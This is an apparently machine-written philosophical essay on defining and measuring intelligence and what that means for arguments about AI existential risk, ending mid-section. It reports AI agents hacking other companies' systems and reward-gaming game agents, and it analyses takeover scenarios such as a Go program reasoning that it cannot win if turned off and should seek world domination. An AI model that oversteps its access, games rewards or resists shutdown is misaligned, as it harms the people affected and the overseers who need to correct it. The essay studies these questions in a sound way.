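# Does conflict over AI presuppose a definition of intelligence? How intelligence is defined and measured, and what that means for judging AI risk

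## What the question asks and the terms it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people use intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, writing programs or holding a conversation. Since the 1950s, some scientists have warned that such systems may outdo people at nearly everything and escape their control. Companies and governments are competing to build such systems first. Both the warnings and the race are about intelligence, which has no agreed definition. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) mentions one definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from more than 70 earlier ones.

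The term "artificial intelligence" has no fixed definition either. Eden (2016) observes in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, that textbooks tend to define AI by whichever problems are considered hard but solvable at the time of writing. Competent chess was once considered beyond the reach of computers. By 2016 a phone could play like a grandmaster, and people had come to consider this trivial.

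The United States government ran into the same difficulty in the autumn of 2026, when it adopted a new term for AI and announced a task force named after it before defining the term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on September 29 to replace the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order gives his science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. An older definition of AI, in a 2020 statute, stands until Congress changes it. Five days after signing the order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". A law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), quotes its purpose as ensuring "that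 America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

Whether that is the wrong order depends on what conflict over AI presupposes. One thing presupposes another when the first cannot be true, or cannot sensibly be done, unless the second is already true.

### Three conflicts

"Conflict over AI" can mean a struggle between people and machines that have escaped human control. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the subject, attributed the danger to scarce resources, which people need to live and for which machines might compete without malice. Smaller losses of control have already happened. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other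 companies' systems, according to Reuters reporting cited in the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Machines could compete with people for resources such as electricity without anyone having defined intelligence, but those who predict this competition may need a definition, because their prediction usually rests on the claim that the machines will be more intelligent than people.

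States and firms are also in conflict with each other. Eden points to the military motives of nations and the commercial motives of companies, and warns that either may loosen its controls on AI to get ahead of a rival. The rivals don't have to agree on what they are racing towards, as long as neither wants the other to get there first.

People also disagree with one another about whether to build such machines at all. Some have proposed outlawing research that could lead to them, and Eden replies that a ban would only drive the work underground. On the other side, an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for voicing concern. (Eden wrote to defend the concern against ridicule, so this account of its critics is hardly neutral.) A missing definition can clearly do harm in this dispute, since the two sides may be talking about different things. Eden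 gives the example of "singularity", a supposed turning point in history, which people used both for the arrival of superhuman machines and for a future in which human beings enhance their own minds with technology. The press confused the first, a nightmare, with the second, which is close to a utopia.

### A meaning, a rule and a scale

Someone who says "define intelligence first" may be asking for one of three things. The first is a meaning, which is what a speaker claims about a person or a machine by calling it intelligent. The second is an operationalisation, a rule that turns an abstract property into something observable, such as a test score. The third is a scale, which settles what the numbers stand for and which comparisons between them make sense. It is possible to have one without the others, such as a dictionary definition that nobody knows how to test for, or a test whose scores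 nobody knows how to compare.

Doctors recognized fever more than two thousand years before they could define it precisely. Physicians in the time of Hippocrates took it as a sign of disease and felt for it with the hand, according to the historical part of *Infrared Thermography in Wound Care, Surgery, and Sports Medicine*, a medical review. Galen, the most influential physician of the Roman world, defined fever as "preternatural heat", as Murphy recalled in *The Use of the Thermometer in the Diagnosis of Fever* (1870). Galen thought the fluids of the body had become putrid, a theory that *Pyrexia*, an address to a Bristol medical society, traces into the writings of much later doctors. Thermometers appeared only at the beginning of the 17th century, and doctors did not generally use them on patients until late in the 19th. In 1868, the German physician Karl August Wunderlich published more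 than a million readings from over 25,000 patients. *Once upon a time, inflammation* recounts that doctors needed measurements like his to define normal temperature and fever precisely.

Treating a fever, then, does not presuppose a definition of temperature. Doctors noticed fevers, rightly worried about them and did what they could, and the exact definition came later, from the measurements. But lacking a definition made their judgments less reliable. Murphy described patients with ague, an illness of recurring chills and fever, who shook until their teeth chattered and crept towards the fire, while the thermometer showed that their bodies were six to eight degrees Fahrenheit hotter than before. A doctor who relied on what the patient felt would have thought the patient's temperature had fallen.

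The analogy between fever and AI is also limited. Galen could examine feverish patients, but nobody has yet examined a machine that surpasses people in virtually every field. The gravest warnings about AI are therefore forecasts, and forecasting may require more precise terms than judging a patient at the bedside does.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The shivering patient shows how a test can fall short of it. "Do you feel hot?" is a usable operationalisation of fever, since anyone can ask it and record the answer. But a patient in the cold stage of ague may say no despite having a fever, because feeling hot depends on more than body temperature. A test of intelligence can go wrong in the same way. For example, an English vocabulary test given to someone who began learning English last year mostly measures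 their English. A doctor can check a patient's report of fever against a thermometer, but there is no such instrument for intelligence, so the case for the validity of intelligence tests has to come from indirect evidence.

Some philosophers, known as operationalists, have tried to avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes them as treating measurement as a set of operations that shape what a term means. In the strictest version, the operations are the whole meaning, so a test of intelligence cannot measure the wrong thing, because "intelligence" means whatever the test measures. But two different tests would then measure two different properties, and their results could never conflict over how intelligent anyone is. The physicist Percy Bridgman, the best-known operationalist, later gave up the claim that the view was a complete theory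 of meaning, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. The philosopher Hasok Chang has since defended a milder form, which concerns how a concept extends to new domains. Anyone who gives a machine a test devised for people is in a similar position, because they are extending the concept of intelligence to a new domain.

### Why "twice as intelligent" needs a true zero

A test can have good validity without establishing what its numbers mean. The standard answer comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers before they lose information about the things measured.

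| Scale | Harmless changes to the numbers | Example | Comparisons it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | More or less |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Also the sizes of gaps |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, weight, kelvins | Also "twice as much" |

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara score 10, 20 and 40 on a test, and the scores indicate only their order. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 1,600, which preserve that order and so contain the same information. Cara's score is twice Ben's before squaring and four times his afterward, so neither ratio measures how much better she did.

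Now let 10, 20 and 40 be temperatures in degrees Celsius. In Fahrenheit they are 50, 68 and 104. The upper gap is twice the lower one on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18), so it makes sense to compare gaps on an interval scale. It still doesn't make sense to compare ratios, because the zero on each scale is a convention. The third temperature is twice the second in Celsius but only about one and a half times the second in Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an object at 60 degrees Celsius, which is not twice as hot as one at 30. On the Kelvin scale, whose zero is absolute, they are at about 333 and 303, so the hotter one is about a tenth hotter.

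"Twice as intelligent" is therefore a claim on a ratio scale, which needs a zero point meaning no intelligence at all. Stevens did not think psychologists had or needed such a point. He classed intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. His 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal. It lists standard scores, which place a person by distance from the average, as interval, but with a question mark.

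This is easy to miss because a test score often looks like a count, and counts form a ratio scale. If Cara solves 40 problems and Ben solves 20, she has solved twice as many. But if the tester adds 20 easy problems that both of them can solve, the totals become 60 and 40. Cara's score is now only 1.5 times Ben's, though neither of them has changed, because the ratio depends on which problems the tester chooses.

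Statisticians have argued over how strictly to apply Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, rejected it as a guide to method, and Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores, though strictly improper, often leads to useful results. None of this gives intelligence a zero point. Even ranking things requires assuming that they differ along one dimension. If one system is better at chess and another at translation, we can't rank them overall until someone decides how much each skill counts. Müller and Cannon doubt that intelligence has only one dimension.

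### The machines in the argument

The classic warning about AI comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that such a machine would also outdo people at designing machines and so could produce better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so it gives a reason to race as well as a reason to worry.

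In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Müller and Cannon quote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't specify how the intellect works or whether it is conscious. It requires more capability than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system roughly as capable as people at most mental tasks.

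Both definitions compare machines with people activity by activity. Applying them requires a way to tell who is ahead in each activity, but not a zero point or a single score, because a machine that is far ahead in every activity is ahead overall however the activities are weighted. The terms "far", "greatly" and "of interest" leave room for argument about borderline cases. Both definitions describe general intelligence, which is ability across many kinds of mental task rather than skill at one.

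The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) stated it in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that, in principle, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The "more or less" allows for exceptions: a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they chose.

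For this purpose Bostrom took intelligence to be roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a goal, whatever the goal is. Whether it is the same as the general intelligence in the definition of superintelligence is disputed. The first answer below starts from the charge that the argument shifts from one meaning to the other.

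### Four answers

Müller and Cannon hold that the standard argument for existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction) fails unless all its premises are true under the same meaning of "intelligence". Others hold that the danger depends on what machines can do, whether or not anyone calls it intelligence. A third view is that intelligence already has a good enough definition, which is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A fourth view is that the danger itself may not depend on a definition, but agreements, laws and forecasts about AI need one.

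## The view that the risk argument fails without one meaning of intelligence

Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses the word "intelligence" in two different ways, not that nobody has defined it. An argument can fail for this reason even if each of its premises is true. For example, someone might argue that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. "Light" means "not heavy" in the first premise and "pale" in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

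In outline, the argument they examine runs like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk to humanity.

Good's intelligence explosion is the usual reason for believing the singularity claim. The risk argument also needs the orthogonality thesis, because an uncontrollable machine would be no danger if it were certain to behave well.

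Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, which the people who make the claim imagine as something like a human mind with more of everything. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. Programmers usually give an AI system an objective and the system looks for the best way to reach it, so the objective stays the same however good the system becomes.

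One might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so the argument doesn't switch meanings. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of the machine's mind, and the rest might still affect its goals. The argument needs a single meaning of intelligence that makes both premises true.

### From the Go board to the world

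Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance could then have just any goal. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it pointless and stop. Such a machine should be able to do the same.

Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs from the AI company DeepMind, already play board games far better than any person, and they threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has imagined a chess computer that does become dangerous, because it works out that it would win more games with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity.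 But that computer is no longer considering only chess moves. Müller and Cannon call this a change of frame, and regard the ability to move between frames as a mark of general intelligence.

They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays much the same: to fight and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This example supports their case less than it seems to, because in giving up the battle the general changes an intermediate goal and keeps the goal it served, which is winning the war.

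Their other illustration is a vastly improved Go program, which they name AlphaGo+++. For the risk argument to work, they claim, some thoughts must be accessible to this program and others not. They list four accessible thoughts and ten inaccessible ones, including these:

| Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank | Winning by better play is more honorable than winning by bribery |
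| I cannot win if someone turns me off | Some things matter more than winning at Go |
| I would win more easily if I dominated the world | World domination may cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal |

Müller and Cannon find the line between the columns arbitrary. They ask why a program that can work out that bank robbery is relevant to Go can't also work out that the value of winning is relevant. They suspect that notions of intelligence form a continuum, from strictly instrumental reasoning to entirely free reflection on goals, and they leave open whether engineers could build a system in the middle.

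AI agents have since gone beyond what their makers intended, as in the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. These incidents make it easier to understand how a system could leave the frame of its task, but they don't settle whether such a system would also question its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake.

### Whether a machine would change its goal

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He could think of no aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

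"Accessible", he pointed out, can mean either that the program can consider a thought or that it can come to believe it. A superintelligent Go program could consider anything a person can. But greater intelligence can make a false thought harder to believe. For example, a clever machine is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing all humans is not bad if the number of wins stays the same, and an intelligent program will see this. If "bad" means "causing more suffering than pleasure", the program can see that the killing would be bad and still have no reason to care.

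Häggström then considered a machine that does reflect on its final goal. The machine aims to make as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would usually mean fewer of them, so it keeps its goal.

He allowed for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful machine threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maker will switch to preserving ecosystems. The paperclip maker should accept and rewrite its own goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

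The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that the machine's goal would then have been, all along, to make paperclips only until something worthier came along. He later admitted that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which is what the two sides disagree about.

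People do seem to revise their final goals. Häggström thought this was because we don't know what our final goals are, or whether we have any, so we try out one after another. The philosopher Leonard Dung offered two other explanations in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). The first is that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. The second is that people and machines may differ, since the training of many AI systems fixes their goals separately from their ability to reason. The first explanation is weaker, because a person on hunger strike still feels hunger but acts on something else, and it is hard to see why the hunger should count as the final goal.

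### Understanding a moral reason and being moved by it

Müller and Cannon considered the possibility that a machine might know what is right but lack any motivation to do it, and treated this as an extra assumption that would need its own defense. Dung argues that the orthogonality thesis meant this from the start. The thesis is about intelligence and final goals, and it is compatible with an intelligent machine being good at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in doing what they recommend. It might also be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. In a post for general readers, also called *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung compares this lack of motive to playing for a football team. If you want your team to win, you have a reason not to start wanting the other team to win, since you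 might then change sides.

This gives the risk argument a single meaning of intelligence, so both premises can be about a machine that outperforms people in virtually every domain, including ethics. Whether the orthogonality thesis is true of intelligence in that sense depends on whether it is possible to understand a moral reason without being moved by it.

Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated, at least to some degree, to do it. Externalists deny this. Internalism threatens the orthogonality thesis only when combined with moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and the view that an intelligent being could discover them. If all three views are true, a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes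 that most of his own defense fails if it is true.

These views have substantial support among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 41 percent favored internalism and 45 percent externalism. But he notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so fewer specialists combine realism with internalism than the separate figures suggest. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, on which moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

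Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect us from a dangerous machine. The theory affects how we should describe the machine, but it doesn't prevent the machine from acting. Suppose a professor of moral philosophy gives excellent advice and never feels any urge to follow it. Strong internalists can accept that she could exist. They say that she isn't sincerely making moral judgments, because she uses the words without meaning them or lacks the concepts. They would have to say the same about a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips.

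Müller and Cannon could answer that such a machine would lack an ability that people have, so it wouldn't be superintelligent. But Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in virtually all domains. Insincere moral judgments also wouldn't make a machine easy to control if it were far better than people at strategy and engineering. In a passage quoted in *the domain of orthogonality*, Bostrom similarly allowed that an agent might be flawless at choosing means and still lack some faculty it would need to grasp moral facts fully.

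A harder problem for the risk argument is that good goals might be likely even if nothing guarantees them. Dung reports that the philosopher Peter Railton, drawing partly on evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If he is right, a system that became superintelligent would probably have acquired moral sensitivity too. In his post, Dung mentions a similar argument from history, that few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence about machines, since those scientists grew up with much the same human attachments as everyone else.

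Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for some results and not others. According to Dung, engineers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward they choose. Some systems trained on video games ended up moving in circles forever because that earned points. But a program that plays one video game has little general intelligence, and Dung leaves it open whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems.

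Even with one meaning of intelligence, the two premises establish less than people sometimes assume, because the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible in principle, while the size of a risk depends on what is likely. Häggström replies that we should give the Moral Realism Tall Order a probability between zero and one, which lowers the risk without removing it. Showing that some risk remains doesn't establish much, since almost anything has some chance of causing a disaster. But Häggström thinks the chance is more than tiny, and puts the probability of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at around 10 percent. He bases that figure on arguments in one of his books, and the two premises alone could not support it.

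Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare us. Häggström recalls Bostrom considering the case where the objectively right thing to do is to maximize pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the machine would have a moral reason to replace them with something more efficient. Bostrom proposed, as a compromise, leaving us the Milky Way and letting the machine convert the rest of the accessible universe.

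### A machine that takes its orders literally

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell ran into the same difficulty on the Munk Debates podcast while debating whether the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. Russell argued that it is. Mitchell asked the audience to imagine a machine that uses up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task. She said such a machine would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied that powerful systems could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to specify in advance a single objective that captures everything people value.

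Part of this is a disagreement about a word. Mitchell's use of "intelligent" may well be closer to ordinary English, since we don't usually call people intelligent if they wreck everything around them to complete a trivial task. But if we accept her usage, we only need another name for the machine. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the orthogonality thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, thinks the word has too many connotations and "efficiency" would be a better term. He keeps "intelligent" because it is well established, and treats it as a synonym of "efficient". David Chalmers went further and restated the argument without relying on the notion of intelligence.

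Mitchell's example also raises the factual question of whether a machine could be capable enough to use up the energy of the universe and still misunderstand a simple request. That seems unlikely, because a machine that had to outwit people would need to understand what they wanted. But it could understand what we meant and still pursue something else, just as a moral philosopher can ignore her own advice. Mitchell's objection therefore works against the claim that a machine would be dangerous because it misunderstood us, but less well against the claim that it would be dangerous because it was indifferent to what we wanted.

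### Many abilities and no single scale

The writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researcher François Chollet both objected in 2017 that intelligence is many things and not one, Chollet in an essay on the intelligence explosion. If they are right, "more intelligent than people" may have no clear meaning. Eden has a related complaint about the general factor, a single statistical dimension that psychologists use to account for much of the correlation between different mental tests. It doesn't explain creative genius, strategic talent or social competence, he argues, or the ability of many animals to use tools and plan ahead. (Whether AI systems have a general factor of their own is a statistical question, which comes later.)

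Häggström agrees that intelligence has many dimensions. He defines an increase in intelligence as an increase in at least one dimension without a decrease in any other. If a person scores 5 for planning, 5 for persuasion and 5 for programming, a machine that scores 9, 8 and 7 is more intelligent by this definition. The definition can't be used to rank the person against a machine that scores 9, 9 and 2.

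But that machine might still be a threat. Dung thinks it plausible that an AI system could overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were superior in some strategically important domains. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), Bostrom never required a single general faculty. He left open how the abilities of a superintelligence might fit together and was willing to credit firms, academic communities and even humankind as a whole with intelligence.

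The objection is stronger against forecasts that treat intelligence as a single quantity. A machine that improves at programming may not improve at persuasion. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain which abilities will improve and why they will improve together.

### Values in the definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They cite Stephen Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), among others. When we call a person intelligent, we describe how they think and also praise it. Definitions of AGI therefore involve choices about what is valuable. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which leaves out work nobody pays for.

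The instrumental definition also involves a choice. A machine that is intelligent only in this sense can pursue its designers' goals but cannot question those goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that we could instead define intelligence to include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, and try to build machines that can disagree with us about goals. That sounds like the general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's dilemma, but Müller and Cannon expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to have this ability, whereas Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether we want to build machines that have it.

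None of this makes the risk argument invalid. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard value-laden assumptions as a flaw, and they give health as another example of a thick concept. People disagree about what health is, but whether a polluted well will make a village ill is a question of fact. Similarly, people who disagree about what counts as intelligence can still investigate whether a particular machine could escape control. Their values do affect which dangers they investigate. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that the best standards for assessing risk might differ between someone who worries most about extinction and someone who worries most about the harm AI does today.

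### Assessing a risk in unclear terms

Eden concluded in 2016 that the difficulty of defining AI undermines our ability to assess its risks. He said we don't know which capabilities engineers could develop in the near future, how long it will take to put them to use, how likely we are to lose control of the results, or under what circumstances this could threaten our existence.

Agreeing on a definition of "artificial intelligence" would not tell us when engineers will develop a given capability or whether anyone will be able to control it. Clear terms would still be of some help, because two forecasters who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive may have different machines in mind, and they can't find out who is right until they settle on one.

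Eden also gave an account of the danger that doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence. He expects harm from indifference rather than malice. His examples are people keeping pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and hunters wiping out the sea mink without meaning to. He says a wider gap in intelligence may make the stronger party more indifferent, but his examples depend on what people could do to the animals and how little they cared.

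Eden compares AI with other powerful technologies, including genetic engineering. In the 1970s, a conference of scientists at Asilomar in California called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA and issued safety guidelines so that the research could go on. They had to specify the experiments, which they could do without defining life. But they had an advantage over people who worry about superintelligence. The study Eden cites for the comparison found that the risks discussed at Asilomar seemed overwhelmingly immediate, while human-level AI then seemed at least fifteen years away.

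### Empty, vague and ambiguous terms

Someone who says that "intelligence" lacks a proper definition may mean that the word is empty, vague or ambiguous. An empty term has no meaning, so nothing could count for or against applying it. Suppose a scientist warned that every frumious machine is dangerous and that the next machine will be frumious. It would follow formally that the next machine will be dangerous, but nobody would have a reason to believe it, because the premises make no claim that could be true. "Intelligence" is not empty in this way, because people who disagree about its definition can still agree that an adult plans better than a toddler and that planning is part of intelligence.

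An argument can be valid even if it uses a vague term. Suppose that heavy rain floods the cellar and that there will be heavy rain tonight. It follows that the cellar will flood, although nobody can say exactly how many millimeters make rain heavy. In a borderline case, such as a moderate shower, we may be unable to say whether the second premise is true. Similarly, the vague words in Bostrom's definition, such as "greatly", don't prevent us from reasoning about a machine that is far ahead of humans.

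Of the three defects, only ambiguity, where a term has more than one meaning, can make a valid-looking argument invalid, and only if the meaning changes partway through the argument. Müller and Cannon are right to object when someone defends the orthogonality thesis by thinking of a narrow optimizer and the singularity claim by thinking of something like a human mind. The remedy is to choose one meaning, such as skill at reaching goals across virtually all the domains in which people are capable, and defend both premises in that sense. People who use the word differently can still follow the argument, as long as they know which meaning it uses.

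## The view that danger depends on what machines can do, whatever it is called

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare dangerous AI to a forest fire, which burns people even if they know no chemistry. They expect machines smarter than people to kill everyone. If machines covered the Earth with their own infrastructure and gave off enough waste heat to boil the oceans, people would die whether or not anyone had defined intelligence.

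Yudkowsky and Soares think the word "intelligence" describes something real about human brains, since humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees won none. They use it as a label for capabilities, without any claim about the internal processes that produce them. A machine that did first-rate research thousands of times faster than the best scientists might not count as truly intelligent on some definitions, but it would change the world just as much.

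The comparison shows that something can do harm before anyone has defined it, but it has the same limit as the comparison with fever, because warnings about superintelligence are forecasts. To predict next summer's fires, a forester doesn't need a definition of fire either, but he does need to know how dry the wood is and how often lightning strikes. Chalmers tried to work out what a forecast of an intelligence explosion would need if it didn't use the word "intelligence".

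### The argument with G and H

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) began with a version of Good's argument that uses the word "intelligence" and ends with a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He admitted that this version makes no sense unless there is such a thing as intelligence and we can compare systems by it. So he restated the argument in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence".

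The restatement uses two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science or to make weapons. Chalmers suggested that G might be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning. If we can create systems with more G than we have, and enough extra G always brings extra H, then both will grow explosively unless something stops them.

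At the end of the section, he made this precise by giving every system a positive number for its G, which is higher the more of the capacity it has, and another number for its H. A system's G′ ("G prime") is the highest G of any system it could create. The premises concern systems "downstream" from us, meaning those in a chain that starts with people and in which each system has more G than its creator.

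1. People can create a system with more G than people have. Downstream from us, G′ also rises at least in proportion to G. In symbols, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b), G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
2. Downstream from us, for any level of H there is a level of G above which every system has more than that much H.
3. Therefore, unless something stops the process, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed ours.

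Suppose people have a G of 100 and the best system we can create has 110. That system has 1.1 times our G, so by the first premise, the best system it can create has at least 1.1 times the G of the best we can create, or 121. The system with 121 can create one with 133.1, and so on. At a steady 10 percent per generation, G is about 117 times its original level after 50 generations. By the second premise, H will pass any given level if the chain goes on long enough.

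If a hundredfold increase in G is enough to worry about, the chain needs only 49 generations at 10 percent each. Chalmers also pointed out that the premises need to be true of only one type of machine, provided that machines of this type can create better machines of the same type.

Chalmers used the term "defeater" for anything that keeps systems from using their capacity to create better ones, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to proceed. He thought a lack of motivation or active prevention was more likely to stop an intelligence explosion than any flaw in the argument's premises. But when he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent such research, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build such machines first. They could reach that view without a definition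 of intelligence, since they were worried about what a rival could do with the machines.

### Explosive on one scale and steady on another

Whether G explodes depends partly on the scale we use to measure it. Suppose four successive machines have a G of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The figure doubles each time, which looks like an explosion. If we use the base-2 logarithm of each number instead (the power to which 2 must be raised to give it), the machines stay in the same order but score 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress.

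Chalmers saw this, writing that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. He proposed considering only measures that fit our intuitive sense of how intelligent things are. This is a concession, because it relies on the sort of judgment that G was supposed to replace. In Stevens's terms, the first premise requires a ratio scale, which nobody has for most mental abilities.

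The second premise, that enough G will bring a given amount of H, is safer because it remains true however we renumber G, as long as we keep the order. We can also choose an H that already has sensible units. For example, H might be how fast a system can break into a well-defended computer network, measured in break-ins per year. The choice of scale for G doesn't affect whether a series of machines gets from one break-in a year to a thousand, or how long that takes. So if there is evidence that H will rise far enough and soon enough, someone worried about danger doesn't need to claim that G explodes.

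The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centered on human beings that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously. This seems right for judging danger, since a burglar's skill at opening locks matters to a homeowner even if only humans care about locks.

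### Finding something for G to be

Chalmers doesn't settle which capacity G is, how to measure it or what function connects it to H, so one can object that he replaced a vague word with an unspecified letter. The reply is that his premises specify what G has to be like, so we can ask anyone who proposes a candidate for evidence that it fits. But until someone provides that evidence, the argument shows only what would follow if such a capacity existed.

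At one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered a parody that shows how little the argument's form proves by itself. Suppose we train a superteacher, someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers thought the parody worth taking seriously. He said that we may not know how to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. The limits of the human brain may also bring diminishing returns. A defender of the original argument has to explain why designing machines differs from teaching in these respects.

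Chalmers offered little evidence for proportionality. He observed that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

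Chalmers could answer that G is design ability and leave intelligence out of it. Thorstad argues that the example then fails for another reason, because it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything. It is also odd to call the gap between Turing and an average person small when we judge design ability by what people manage to design. Removing the word "intelligence" exposes a weakness it had covered up, which is that the example shows a clever person making a useful machine when the argument requires a machine that is good at making machines.

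### Whether the growth would last

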